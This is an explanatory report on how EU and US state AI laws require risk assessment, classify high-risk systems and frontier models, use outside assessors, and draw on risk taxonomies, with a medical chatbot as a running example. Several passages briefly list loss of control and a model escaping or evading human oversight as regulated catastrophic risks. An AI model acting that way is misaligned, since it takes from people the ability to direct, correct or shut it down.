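# Risk assessment methods and independent assessment bodies in AI regulation

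## What risk assessment and independent assessment mean in AI law

Risk assessment means finding out what harm a product or activity could do, how probable and severe that harm would be, and whether the risk is acceptable. Engineers, doctors and insurers were doing it long before anyone applied it to AI. Since 2024, legislators in the European Union and several US states have required companies that develop AI to do it. The EU's AI Act, published in July 2024, covers AI used in products such as surgical robots and for purposes such as sorting job applications. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws for developers of the most capable general-purpose models, and these laws cover only catastrophic harms.

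Such laws only partly specify how a company should carry out the assessment and who outside the company, if anyone, must check it. Most of the dispute about these laws concerns what they leave to the companies.

### Hazard, harm and risk

A hazard is anything that could cause harm. Harm is damage such as an injury, a loss of property or, in the AI Act, a violation of someone's fundamental rights, for example through discrimination. The Act defines risk as the combination of a harm's probability and its severity. In a home with a small child, the boiling water in a kettle is a hazard and a scald is the harm. Putting the kettle on a high shelf lowers the risk because the child is less likely to reach it, even though the water is just as hot.

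Risk managers usually work through four steps, much as careful parents do when a kettle's cord hangs over the edge of the counter. The parents first identify the risk that a child could pull the kettle down. They then analyse it, noting that the child can reach the cord, pulls at most things within reach, and would be seriously burned by a full kettle. Next, they evaluate the risk by comparing it with what they are prepared to accept, and decide it is too high. Finally, they treat it by buying a kettle with a short cord and keeping it against the wall. A visitor may still leave the kettle near the edge, so the parents must judge whether this remaining risk, called the residual risk, is acceptable. "Risk assessment" covers identifying, analysing and evaluating, while "risk management" also includes treatment and repeating the whole process when something changes.

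The early steps are harder with AI. Everyone knows that boiling water burns, and a scald is easy to see. But when software ranks job applicants, each person it turns down sees only their own rejection, and nobody sees the pattern across applicants. According to the European Commission's *AI Act*, a public guide to the law, it is often impossible to find out why an AI system reached a decision, so it is hard to tell whether someone was unfairly disadvantaged. The preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), the amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, lists risks specific to AI, including bias, unpredictable behaviour, poor accuracy, vulnerability to attack and lack of transparency. None of these risks has a record of harm comparable to a hospital's record of burns.

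### Who assesses, and what an assessor does

When a kettle's manufacturer checks its own product, this is called self-assessment, or first-party assessment. Nobody knows the product better, but the manufacturer has an interest in a favourable result. A hotel chain about to order five thousand kettles can check them as a customer, the second party. It wants a truthful answer for its own purposes and has no reason to share what it finds. A laboratory that neither makes nor buys kettles is a third party. A hospital that tries out a diagnostic tool on its own patient records before buying it is also a second party, though people sometimes mistake this for independent assessment.

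Third-party assessors are rarely free of all ties to the company they assess, because that company normally pays them. Legislators tend to allow the payment but restrict its terms. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, for example, a developer may pay its auditor but may not make the fee depend on the result.

What an assessor does also varies, and four terms need keeping apart:

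- Testing measures how a product behaves. A laboratory tips the kettle over and measures the spill; an AI tester gives a model a set of dangerous requests and counts how many it fulfils.
- Auditing compares what an organisation does with a set of criteria, through records, interviews and sometimes repeated tests.
- Certification is a written statement, normally from a third party, that a product or a management system meets stated requirements.
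- Accreditation is a check on the checker: a finding, usually by a national accreditation body, that a laboratory or certifier is competent for a stated kind of work.

The differences between testing, auditing and accreditation matter in practice. A developer may invite outsiders to test a model before release without anyone checking whether its staff follow their own safety procedures. A company can pass an audit and still sell a dangerous product if the audit's criteria are weak. Accreditation is evidence about the laboratory that tests products, and doesn't show that any particular product is safe.

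### How EU product law works

The AI Act follows the approach of the EU's rules for products such as toys, lifts and medical devices. Legislators write general requirements and leave the technical detail to standards bodies. A standard becomes a harmonised standard once the EU cites it in its Official Journal. A manufacturer that follows a harmonised standard gets a presumption of conformity, which means that authorities initially assume the product complies. Manufacturers may choose another method, but then they have to show that it meets the requirement.

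A conformity assessment, carried out before a product is sold, shows whether the product meets the requirements. The maker of a kettle can do this alone, but the maker of an artificial heart valve needs a notified body, an outside assessor that a member state has approved for the purpose. According to *Notification*, by Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, a national notifying authority verifies that the body is fit for the work, designates it, and tells the European Commission and the other member states. Only bodies approved in this way may carry out outside conformity assessments under the AI Act.

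The manufacturer then signs a declaration and puts the CE marking on the product. The marking is the manufacturer's own statement that the product complies, though shoppers often mistake it for official approval. A kettle, for example, can carry it without any outside check. Part of the protection therefore comes after the product goes on sale. Manufacturers must follow up problems with products already in use, and national market surveillance authorities can demand documents, test samples and order a product off the market.

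The AI Act first sorts AI systems by risk. The European Commission describes four levels: nine prohibited practices, such as social scoring; high-risk systems; systems with mainly transparency duties; and the many remaining systems, which the Act barely regulates. Only high-risk systems go through the full procedure. A system can be high-risk because it is a product regulated under the laws listed in Annex I, or a safety component of one. It can also be high-risk because its use appears in Annex III, which includes credit scoring, exam marking and recruitment. Most duties fall on the provider, the organisation that develops the system, or has it developed, and sells it or puts it into service under its own name. The deployer, which uses the system in its own work, has fewer duties. For most Annex III uses, the provider carries out the conformity assessment itself.

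This arrangement depends heavily on the standards, because providers would look to them for an actual method. The October 2026 update of the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline of the law's implementation, lists one published harmonised standard, on quality management. The others were still in development.

### Laws on frontier models

Under the American state laws, by contrast, a developer writes and publishes its own rules and must then legally follow them. These laws contain no detailed safety requirements for the model and no counterpart to the CE marking.

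California went first with SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 29 September 2025 and which took effect on 1 January 2026 (DLA Piper, *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models*, 2025). It mainly requires large frontier developers to write, implement, comply with and publish a "frontier AI framework" (Public.Law, *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*). New York and Illinois adopted the same template (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). A frontier model is one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and a large frontier developer is one with annual revenue above $500 million. In New York and Illinois, catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a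 single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

The New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, the final version of that state's RAISE Act, lists ten topics that a developer's framework must address, including the thresholds for judging whether a model has dangerous capabilities. The developer chooses the thresholds, the tests and the safeguards that follow from them. The legislators found that the major developers had already been publishing such frameworks voluntarily, but that not all of them gave consistent and sufficient information. The Act therefore made the practice mandatory, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Breaking one's own framework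 counts as a violation, which gives a developer some reason to promise little. However, a developer cannot quietly weaken its framework later, because it must publish any material change with a justification within thirty days.

The EU has a voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose models. The Commission presents it as a practical tool comparable to harmonised standards, but the European Parliament notes that only a harmonised standard can give a presumption of conformity.

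Illinois departed from the template by requiring a yearly outside audit, and California has since passed two laws about auditors. The first creates a state designation for "independent verification organisations" (IVOs), meaning AI auditors with demonstrated expertise in assessing AI risks (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). The second sets up a public register of AI auditors (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026).

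| Law | Who is covered | Who assesses | When the duties apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk rules | Providers of high-risk AI systems, with some duties for deployers | The provider, or a notified body for some systems | 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III; 2 August 2028 for AI in products under Annex I |
| EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI | Providers of general-purpose models that choose to sign | Mainly the provider | Voluntary; the AI Act duties behind it since 2 August 2025, with enforcement since 2 August 2026 |
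| California SB 53 | Frontier developers, with the heaviest duties on large ones | The developer | 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | As in California | The developer | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | As in California | The developer, plus an independent auditor every year | 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 1 January 2028 |
| California SB 813 | AI auditors that seek designation as IVOs | An IVO, if a company chooses to hire one | State agency must set criteria by 1 January 2028 |
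| California AB 1405 | Anyone who offers or conducts a covered AI audit | Registered auditors only | 1 January 2029 |

The Digital Omnibus postponed the EU's high-risk dates, originally 2 August 2026 for Annex III and 2 August 2027 for Annex I, because standards and national arrangements were late. A type of system lawfully on the EU market before its date can generally stay there without meeting the new rules until its provider significantly changes the design. Of the assessment duties in the table, only those of SB 53 and the EU's rules for general-purpose models were in force at the start of December 2026, so much of the argument about these laws is, for now, about their texts.

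### Two charges and a reply

Critics say the laws require risk assessment without supplying a method. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, made a related complaint when she signed the original RAISE Act. In a memorandum quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected to broad obligations "without adequate specificity". She seems to have been more concerned about the burden on companies than the quality of their assessments, and the remedy was to align the Act with California's law. This made it clearer what a framework must cover, but developers could still decide how to measure a catastrophic risk and how much of it is too much.

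Other AI laws also leave assessment methods unspecified. Illinois requires auditors to deliver a detailed assessment of a developer's "internal controls" but does not define the term. According to a California State Assembly analysis, an earlier draft of California's SB 813 would have had a state commission write the standards for assessing AI systems. Under the law as passed, organisations that apply to become independent verification organisations (IVOs) propose their own benchmarks and methods. The EU intends its harmonised standards to supply methods, but most of this work is unfinished.

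The second criticism is that too few independent bodies check the work. It combines two complaints that call for different remedies. The first is that the laws seldom require an outside check. Within Annex III, only biometric systems, such as facial recognition, can currently involve a notified body. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) points out that California and New York have no counterpart to the Illinois audit. New York's legislators had passed an audit requirement, but the final text omitted it after what the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) describes as months of negotiation under heavy industry influence. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, presents SB 813 as a first-in-the-nation framework for third-party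 assessment, which is fair, but no company has to hire an IVO. The second complaint is that there may not be enough competent assessors even for the checks that the laws do require. EU legislators partly conceded this in the Digital Omnibus, where they blamed a heavier compliance burden than they had expected on late standards and late national frameworks for conformity assessment.

Defenders of the laws reply that flexible duties suit a fast-changing technology. A test written into a statute in 2024 would fit the models of that year, and amending a statute takes a long time. Some of the laws make room for revision: California's agency must keep its criteria for IVOs up to date with the technology, and New York's Department of Financial Services can add reporting requirements by regulation. Flexibility also lets companies fit the work to their own organisation. The European Union gave that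 as a reason for dropping a compulsory template for providers' plans for monitoring high-risk systems after sale. Yet the regulation's drafters evidently thought providers still needed some method, since it obliges the Commission to publish a voluntary template by 2 September 2027, and its preamble contains a warning that late guidance and standards could lead to uneven application across member states.

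Rapid change is a good reason not to fix a particular test in law, but it doesn't follow that the company alone should decide which test to use. If anything, a developer that can choose its own method has more need of a competent outside assessor. The law firm Cooley (2026) sees the Illinois audit as a step in that direction, from documenting how a company manages risk to demonstrating that the process works. But without an agreed method, an outside assessor has little to audit against except the company's own framework. The Illinois auditors will have that framework and the Act's list of topics.

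## Deciding which AI systems must be assessed

A company must first find out whether the law requires it to assess an AI system's risks. Under the EU AI Act, this depends mainly on the system's purpose. Under the American frontier laws, it depends on the amount of computation used to train a model and the developer's revenue. Four examples show how this works: software that ranks job applicants, a tool that schedules meetings, an AI component that stops a lift in an emergency, and a frontier model.

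The EU AI Act's high-risk rules cover only AI systems, which the Act defines as machine-based systems that infer from their inputs how to generate outputs such as predictions or decisions. A mechanical brake that grips whenever a lift exceeds a fixed speed does not infer anything, so it falls outside the Act. If a system meets the definition, the provider checks it against the prohibited practices, then the rules for products, and then the list of uses in Annex III.

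### Prohibited practices

Article 5 bans certain practices, some of them only in particular settings. An employer may not use software that infers workers' emotions from their faces, except for medical or safety reasons. Outside workplaces and schools, the same software is high-risk but not prohibited, according to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026).

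In the Digital Omnibus, the European Parliament and Council extended the bans to systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The extension applies from 2 December 2026. A provider can break this rule without intending such images if its system foreseeably and reproducibly generates them and lacks reasonable safeguards. High-risk classification, by contrast, usually depends on the purpose the provider states.

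None of the four examples is a prohibited practice.

### AI in regulated products

Under Article 6(1), an AI system that is an Annex I product, or a safety component of one, is high-risk only if the law on that product requires a third-party conformity assessment. Annex I covers lifts, toys, medical devices, radio equipment and many other products.

The original Act called something a safety component if it fulfilled a safety function, or if its failure would endanger the health and safety of persons or property. It did not explain "safety function". The legislators concluded that this could stretch the high-risk class further than the risks justified, and in the Omnibus they narrowed it:

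- A component now fulfils a safety function only if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of persons or property.
- AI that serves solely non-safety aspects of user assistance, performance optimisation, efficiency, automation, convenience or quality control is not a safety component.
- A product that needs third-party assessment only for reasons unrelated to health and safety, such as radio interference, no longer brings its AI into the high-risk class.

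The change is smaller than it looks, because AI whose failure would endanger health and safety still counts as a safety component, whatever its purpose. The European Commission gives the example of AI that makes a household gas appliance burn more efficiently. Saving energy is not a safety function, but the AI is a safety component if a malfunction could produce carbon monoxide. The Commission published this example in May 2026, before the amendment, and had already interpreted "safety function" in almost the same words that the legislators later adopted. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) calls the Omnibus changes as a whole "more cosmetic than real", and the texts largely support that view for this definition. Damage to property may be an exception, because the new provision on failures mentions only health and safety. An optimisation tool whose failure could flood an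 empty building but hurt nobody now seems to fall outside the definition.

An AI component that stops a lift is high-risk because its purpose is to prevent injury and EU law requires a notified body to be involved before a new lift goes into service. Calling the component an efficiency feature would not change its classification. The Commission treats AI that times a lift's doors as a safety component even if the provider intends only efficient operation, because a malfunction could injure someone.

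This route can miss dangerous systems because it depends on how other laws treat the product. For example, an AI system that controls the heating element of an internet-connected kettle could leave it on until the kettle catches fire. The system is a safety component, but it is not classed as high-risk because the maker may assess the kettle's safety without an outside body. The rule can also include fairly harmless systems, because it sets no minimum severity of harm. Software that times a lift's doors, and could at worst bruise a passenger, is in the same class as the component that stops a falling lift.

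The Omnibus also exempted AI in machinery, such as a robot's system for detecting people nearby, from most of the Act's direct requirements. Such AI can still be high-risk, but its requirements will come from the EU's machinery law, which the Commission must amend in time for 2 August 2028.

### The uses listed in Annex III

Annex III names eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services and benefits, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes. A system is high-risk under Annex III only if its provider intends it for one of the specific uses listed within these areas.

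Recruitment is such a use, so the applicant-ranking tool is high-risk. The European Commission describes a tool that compares CVs with a job description and shows recruiters the "top 5 candidates". The tool is high-risk even though recruiters can overrule it, because human involvement does not change the system's purpose.

An ordinary meeting scheduler stays outside the high-risk rules because it has no listed use. McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight* cites another example from the guidelines, software that allocates shifts according to behavioural signals such as punctuality. This software is high-risk because Annex III covers allocating work based on individual behaviour.

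Because so much depends on the stated purpose, a provider might try to avoid the rules by wording that purpose carefully. The European Commission has tried to prevent this. If a provider presents a chatbot as suitable for almost anything, and high-risk uses are feasible and foreseeable, the chatbot counts as high-risk. Excluding recruitment in the terms of service is no defence if the sales material promotes the chatbot for sorting CVs. A provider that splits a ranking tool into harmless-looking modules must still classify the combination.

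The list still covers some systems that seem to pose little risk. AI that writes a job description from a recruiter's own list of tasks and qualifications is exempt. If the AI works out the qualifications itself, the Commission considers it high-risk, apparently even when a café is hiring one waiter. The list also leaves out some systems that can have serious consequences. Accounting firms are legally required to detect money laundering, but a firm that uses AI to do this acts on its own behalf, not for the police. The Commission therefore places the system outside the law-enforcement uses, although a false alarm could do real damage to an innocent client.

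### Exemptions and the rule on profiling

Article 6(3) lets a provider exempt an Annex III system that does not materially influence decisions. The system must meet at least one of four conditions, illustrated here with examples from the Act's preamble and the draft guidelines:

- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting school applications by the grade applied for.
- It improves the result of a completed human activity, such as polishing a text that someone has already drafted.
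- It detects patterns in past decisions, such as anomalies in a teacher's grading, and does not replace or influence the human assessment without proper human review.
- It prepares for an assessment, for example by giving a benefits officer the relevant legal provisions.

A tool that schedules job interviews is exempt from assessment because, although it is part of recruitment, it only matches calendars and sends reminders. A tool that ranks applicants is not exempt, because its scores influence who gets the job.

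The ranking tool also fails to qualify for the exemption because it profiles people, and a system with an Annex III use that profiles people is always high-risk. Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as performance at work, reliability or health. The European Commission gives the example of software that looks for inconsistencies in a company's hiring decisions. The provider can exempt the software if it analyses anonymised past decisions, but not if it also evaluates the personal characteristics of individual recruiters, because that is profiling.

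The provider makes this decision itself. Once a condition applies, nobody has to examine separately whether the system is dangerous, and the Commission accepts that some risks may remain. The provider must document its reasoning before sale and register the system in an EU database. Market surveillance authorities can re-examine the classification, order corrections and fine a provider that misclassified a system to avoid the rules. The Omnibus kept the registration requirement but removed the short summary of the provider's grounds, so the public can see which condition a provider relies on but not why. Authorities can still demand the full reasoning.

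The database has a larger gap, because it covers providers that accept that their system falls under Annex III and claim an exemption, but not those that decide Annex III doesn't apply. The second route is probably the easier way for a provider to avoid the high-risk classification, since an authority would have to learn of the system some other way, such as through a complaint.

### Thresholds for general-purpose models

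A frontier model has no single purpose, so legislators have used training computation as a rough indicator of what it can do. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The provider must then evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, and report serious incidents. The American state laws set the threshold ten times higher, at 10^26. A chatbot built on the model is a separate AI system, which in the EU can also be high-risk.

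A common rule of thumb estimates training computation as six times the number of parameters (the model's adjustable values) times the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 17 trillion tokens takes about 10^25 operations, and training one with 500 billion parameters on 34 trillion tokens takes about 10^26. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations is subject to the EU's systemic-risk rules but not to the frontier-model duties in any of the three state laws.

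If a developer trains a model using more than 10^26 operations, its duties depend on whether its revenue exceeds $500 million. In Illinois, a developer with revenue of $300 million must publish a basic report on each new frontier model and notify the state of critical safety incidents, but it doesn't need a frontier AI framework or a yearly audit. Illinois counts affiliates' revenue, so a small laboratory within a large corporate group can still count as a large developer.

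These numbers are practical to use because a developer can estimate computation before training starts and find revenue in its accounts, whereas it discovers many capabilities only by testing the finished model. But neither number measures how dangerous a model is. An inefficient training run can exceed the computation threshold and produce a mediocre model, while a developer with better methods can produce a dangerous one below it. A developer can also stay below the threshold by training a small model on the outputs of a stronger one. Illinois counts the original training run and later modifications, such as fine-tuning, but its definition does not mention the computation used to produce those outputs. The revenue threshold lets a start-up with a highly capable model and few customers avoid the audit.

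The EU has more room than Illinois to correct for models that a compute threshold wrongly includes or leaves out. A provider whose model was trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations may argue that it poses no systemic risk, and the Commission may designate a model below that threshold as posing systemic risk, considering factors such as benchmark results and the number of users. The Commission can also change the threshold without a new act of Parliament and Council. In Illinois, the state agency can only recommend changes to the legislature, in a yearly report starting in 2029.

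### Do the classes reflect measured risk?

The AI Act defines risk by probability and severity, but its legislators did not estimate either for each high-risk use listed in Annex III. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) traces the Act's risk levels to an abstract, top-down assessment by the EU legislators and the Commission. In *Truly Risk-Based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the law professor Martin Ebers similarly argued that important provisions of the Act are not truly risk-based, though he thought careful implementation could fix this. On this view, Annex III is a political list. It covers recruitment tools regardless of how carefully they were tested, but not harmful systems built for purposes it doesn't list.

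Article 7 allows the Commission to add a use to the list if the use falls within one of the eight areas and poses a risk at least as great as that of the uses already listed. The Commission must consider eleven criteria, including how widely people use the system, how autonomously it acts, whether it has already caused harm, how many people it could affect, whether they can avoid or reverse its results, and what benefits it brings. It can also remove a use that no longer poses a significant risk, provided that overall protection does not fall. Parliament or the Council can block either change.

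The criteria bring evidence into the process, but they have no weights or numerical threshold, so two careful officials could apply them to the same system and disagree. The Commission also cannot add a ninth area; that would take an amendment to the Act. *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021) pointed out this limit in the original proposal, and the final Act kept it. A companion chatbot that encourages a lonely user to self-harm, for example, fits none of the eight areas unless it also does something listed, such as inferring emotions from the user's voice.

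Defenders of fixed lists reply that the lists give legal certainty. A company can check its obligations before it invests in a product, and the classification is the same in every member state. If regulators instead scored each system on possible harm scenarios, companies would dispute the estimates, and for new uses there would be little data to settle the dispute. Requiring measured risk before classifying a system would also be somewhat circular, because the high-risk label is the reason a provider has to measure the risk.

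That is a good reason to have a list, but a weaker reason to have this particular one, since the legislators could have published the evidence for each entry. The certainty is also limited, as the Commission's draft explanation of Annex III alone is nearly 150 pages long.

### Attempts to classify real systems

The best-known attempt to classify AI systems under the draft EU AI Act suggests that it was often unclear, at least at first, which systems were high-risk. In 2023 appliedAI, a German initiative that promotes the use of AI in business, reviewed 106 AI systems used in companies. It judged 18% to be high-risk and 42% to be low-risk, and could not decide about the remaining 40%. The high-risk share of its sample could therefore have been anywhere from 18% to 58%, whereas the European Commission had expected 5% to 15% of AI systems to be high-risk. These figures are a poor guide to the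 share today, because the sample did not represent all AI systems and the legislators had not yet settled the final exemptions.

There is little newer evidence. *Self-Service or Not?* (2026), a study of practitioners in an industrial setting, reports that earlier theoretical analyses found the classification rules complex and concluded that applying them requires specialist expertise. It found no earlier empirical study of how practitioners, particularly those without legal training, apply the rules. These practitioners will often have to decide whether their company's system is high-risk.

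The European Commission's guidelines should help, but they were due by 2 February 2026 (Bollard, King and colleagues, 2026, *High Risk AI System Guidance Published*), and the Commission did not publish the draft until 19 May. According to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*, it then extended the consultation to 23 July and planned to adopt the final version by the end of the year. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. Secure Privacy, which sells compliance software, still expects authorities to start from the Commission's reading and advises companies that depart from it to document their reasons. For AI in products, the draft already needs correction because it quotes the definition of a safety component that legislators replaced in July.

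## Listing the risks: taxonomies and other ways to find them

Once a provider knows that the law covers its system, it has to work out what could go wrong. It can't estimate or reduce a risk it hasn't thought of. The laws differ widely in how much they help assessors identify risks. The results can also differ widely, as the example of a chatbot that answers patients' questions about symptoms and medicines shows.

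### What each law tells assessors to look for

For high-risk systems, the EU AI Act describes the risks broadly instead of listing them. *Article 9* requires providers to identify "the known and the reasonably foreseeable risks" to health, safety or fundamental rights when people use the system as intended. Providers must also evaluate the risks of foreseeable misuse and any others that emerge after sale. *Recital 65*, in the Act's preamble, explains that this misuse includes any use that may result from readily predictable human behaviour. For example, some patients will ask a chatbot meant for minor ailments about chest pain.

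The Act doesn't define a reasonably foreseeable risk, so it's unclear whether a provider must know the research literature or only anticipate what an ordinary competent company would. Article 9 also covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information. The provider of a medical chatbot must therefore consider the risk of it recommending wrong doses, but can probably ignore the risk that local clinics will close as patients move online.

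The EU's voluntary Code of Practice is more specific, though it covers the most advanced general-purpose models and not the products built on them. Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, companies that sign the Code must always examine four "specified" risks:

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) harm:** a model makes it much easier to cause an attack or accident, or makes the result much worse.
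- **Loss of control:** people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.
- **Cyber offence:** a model enables large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, for example by finding vulnerabilities automatically.
- **Harmful manipulation:** a model helps someone distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful decision-makers.

Signatories must also search for other systemic risks. They start by listing possible risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole, using research, incident reports and information about similar models. They then examine the nature and sources of each risk. The Code lists 37 possible sources, including a model's ability to evade human oversight and its number of users. Finally, they decide which risks are systemic. A systemic risk must be specific to the most advanced capabilities, have a significant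 impact on the EU market and be able to spread widely through the products built on the model.

That last step can exclude many risks. For example, invented medical facts may harm many people, but weaker models also produce them, so a developer could argue that the risk is not specific to advanced models.

Illinois has a much narrower definition of catastrophic risk, which requires both large-scale harm from a single incident and one of three kinds of conduct by the model. The only crimes that count as such conduct are cyberattacks, murder, assault, extortion and theft. The definition excludes lawful federal activity, information available in similar form from a source other than an AI model, and harm involving other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. Davis Wright Tremaine calls the definition virtually identical to those of California and New York, so a developer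 can use much the same list in all three states.

Suppose a faulty update makes a frontier model recommend ten times the proper dose of a common medicine, and 200 people die. That is four times the Illinois threshold of 50 deaths or serious injuries. But the model has not helped with a weapon, escaped control, or carried out a cyberattack or one of the listed crimes, so the developer would not have to cover this risk in its frontier AI framework. Legislators may reasonably have left such cases to medical and product liability law, but "catastrophic" in the statute clearly doesn't cover every disaster that a model could cause.

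### How taxonomies sort risks

A taxonomy is a classification of risks. An assessor can use one as a checklist, asking of each category whether the system could cause that kind of harm. There are several ways to build one:

- **By cause.** This helps with choosing a remedy. If a chatbot reveals patient records because a hacker broke in, the provider needs better security. If the model memorised the records during training, the provider needs to change the training data. A draft by NIST (2026), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, takes this approach to attacks on AI systems, sorting them by features such as the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge.
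- **By domain of harm.** This helps with assigning the work, since a privacy lawyer and a pharmacist will notice different problems.
- **By who is affected.** NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023), a voluntary guide for organisations, mentions individuals, groups, organisations, communities, society, the environment and the planet. For the chatbot, this would remind an assessor to consider relatives and doctors as well as patients.

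The largest collection of AI risks is at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). *The AI risk repository* (Slattery, 2026) describes it as a living database of 1,725 risks from 74 taxonomies and frameworks. The researchers extracted the risks from published documents, recorded supporting quotations and page numbers, and sorted them in two ways. The collection has grown since December 2025, when the MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Update* (2025) counted just over 1,600 risks from 65 frameworks.

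The MIT AI Risk Repository's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?* sets out both classifications. The causal one asks whether a human or an AI system caused the risk, whether the outcome was intentional, and whether it arose before or after deployment. Each question also has an "other" answer, which makes 27 possible combinations. The second classification has seven domains, divided into 24 subdomains:

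1. Discrimination and toxicity
2. Privacy and security
3. Misinformation
4. Malicious actors
5. Human-computer interaction
6. Socioeconomic and environmental harms
7. AI system safety, failures and limitations

Different frameworks often describe the same danger, so the total of 1,725 counts some dangers more than once. The number in each category shows how often the frameworks describe that kind of risk, not how probable or severe it is.

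NIST has a shorter list. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), a supplement on generative AI, describes twelve risks that this technology creates or makes worse:

- CBRN information or capabilities
- confabulation, meaning false content that a model presents confidently
- dangerous, violent or hateful content
- data privacy
- environmental impacts
- harmful bias or homogenisation
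- human-AI configuration, which includes relying too heavily on a system
- information integrity
- information security
- intellectual property
- obscene, degrading or abusive content
- value chain and component integration, meaning problems with parts and data from suppliers

NIST included only risks for which it saw empirical evidence in July 2024. It left out speculative risks from more advanced future systems, so loss of control is not among its twelve risks. The Code of Practice, by contrast, asks signatories to consider where current trends in research and adoption may lead.

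NIST is also revising its main framework. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. In August 2026, NIST still described the revision as in progress. The instruction does not cover the generative AI supplement, but if NIST applied it there too, the entries on information integrity, environmental impacts and harmful bias would be the obvious ones to change.

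### One chatbot, three lists

The table applies three lists to the medical chatbot. The Code covers only the model behind the chatbot, but a chatbot provider could still consult it for ideas.

| What could go wrong | MIT AI Risk Repository | NIST | Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chatbot invents a dose and a patient takes it | False or misleading information | Confabulation | Not a specified risk; "hallucination" is a possible source |
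| A patient with chest pain trusts the chatbot and calls an ambulance too late | Overreliance and unsafe use | Human-AI configuration | No specific entry |
| The advice is worse in Polish than in English | Unequal performance across groups | Harmful bias or homogenisation | Not a specified risk; discriminatory bias is a possible source |
| The chatbot reveals a patient's records | Compromise of privacy | Data privacy | Not a specified risk; privacy is an example to consider |
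| The chatbot helps someone develop a biological weapon | Weapons development and mass harm | CBRN information or capabilities | Specified risk |
| Over several years, patients stop trusting their own judgement about symptoms | Loss of human agency and autonomy | Partly, as over-reliance | No specific entry |
| A pharmacy's AI ordering system acts on the chatbot's mistake | Multi-agent risks | Largely missed | Not a specified risk; interaction between systems is a possible source |
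| The chatbot rightly advises seeing a doctor today, but no clinic has an appointment | Missed | Missed | Missed |

The MIT list covers the most risks, and its entry on overreliance mentions medical emergencies. NIST's list covers most of the immediate dangers to patients and is quicker to use. The Code's four specified risks include only the weapon, although a diligent assessor would find more by working through its longer lists of examples and sources. The weapon is also the only clear candidate in the table under the Illinois definition.

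None of the lists includes the missing appointment. Their categories describe what an AI system does or how people use it. Here the chatbot has worked correctly, but the patient may still come to harm because the service around it has failed.

### Methods that do not start from a list

**Scenario analysis** means describing, step by step, how harm could happen. For example, a parent asks the chatbot about a feverish child and gives the child's weight in pounds, but the chatbot reads the number as kilograms and recommends more than twice the proper dose. Writing down the steps shows where someone could have prevented the harm, such as by having the chatbot confirm the unit. Under the Code, signatories must develop scenarios for every systemic risk they identify, but they decide how many are appropriate and how detailed to make them. Scenarios take few resources to write and are easy to understand,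 but they depend on the writer's imagination.

**System-theoretic process analysis (STPA)** is a more methodical approach, which the engineer Nancy Leveson developed at MIT. Analysts first state which losses they want to prevent, such as a patient's death. They then draw a diagram of everyone and everything that controls the process, including the instructions and feedback that pass between them. For each instruction, they ask how it could become unsafe. The chatbot's instruction to call an ambulance could fail in four ways:

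- The chatbot doesn't give it, although the patient describes a stroke.
- It gives it for mild headaches, and the patient learns to ignore it.
- It gives it too late, after ten more questions.
- It withdraws it too soon, when the patient reports feeling a little better.

Finally, the analysts look for the causes of each failure. The model's assessment of the symptoms may have been wrong, or the app may have placed the warning below the edge of a small screen. This method could find the missing appointment if the analysts had included the clinic in their diagram. But it takes time and trained people, and the analysts have to decide what counts as part of the system.

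**Incident reports** can reveal risks that nobody imagined. Article 9 requires providers to evaluate risks that emerge from data collected after sale, and the Code suggests reviewing incident databases. In Illinois, frontier developers will have to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours of learning enough to reasonably believe one has occurred. But the state exempted these reports from freedom-of-information requests, and its yearly summary will include only anonymised, aggregated information from them. Other developers may therefore hear of an incident but not learn enough to prevent another.

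NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists sharing incident information as an area that needs more work. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", which a White House order of September 2026 told federal agencies to write instead of "artificial intelligence", according to Dickey's *AI by any other name?*.) Even with better sharing, reports cover only harm that somebody noticed and traced to the system. A patient who recovered a week late because of a system's poor advice will probably never report the delay.

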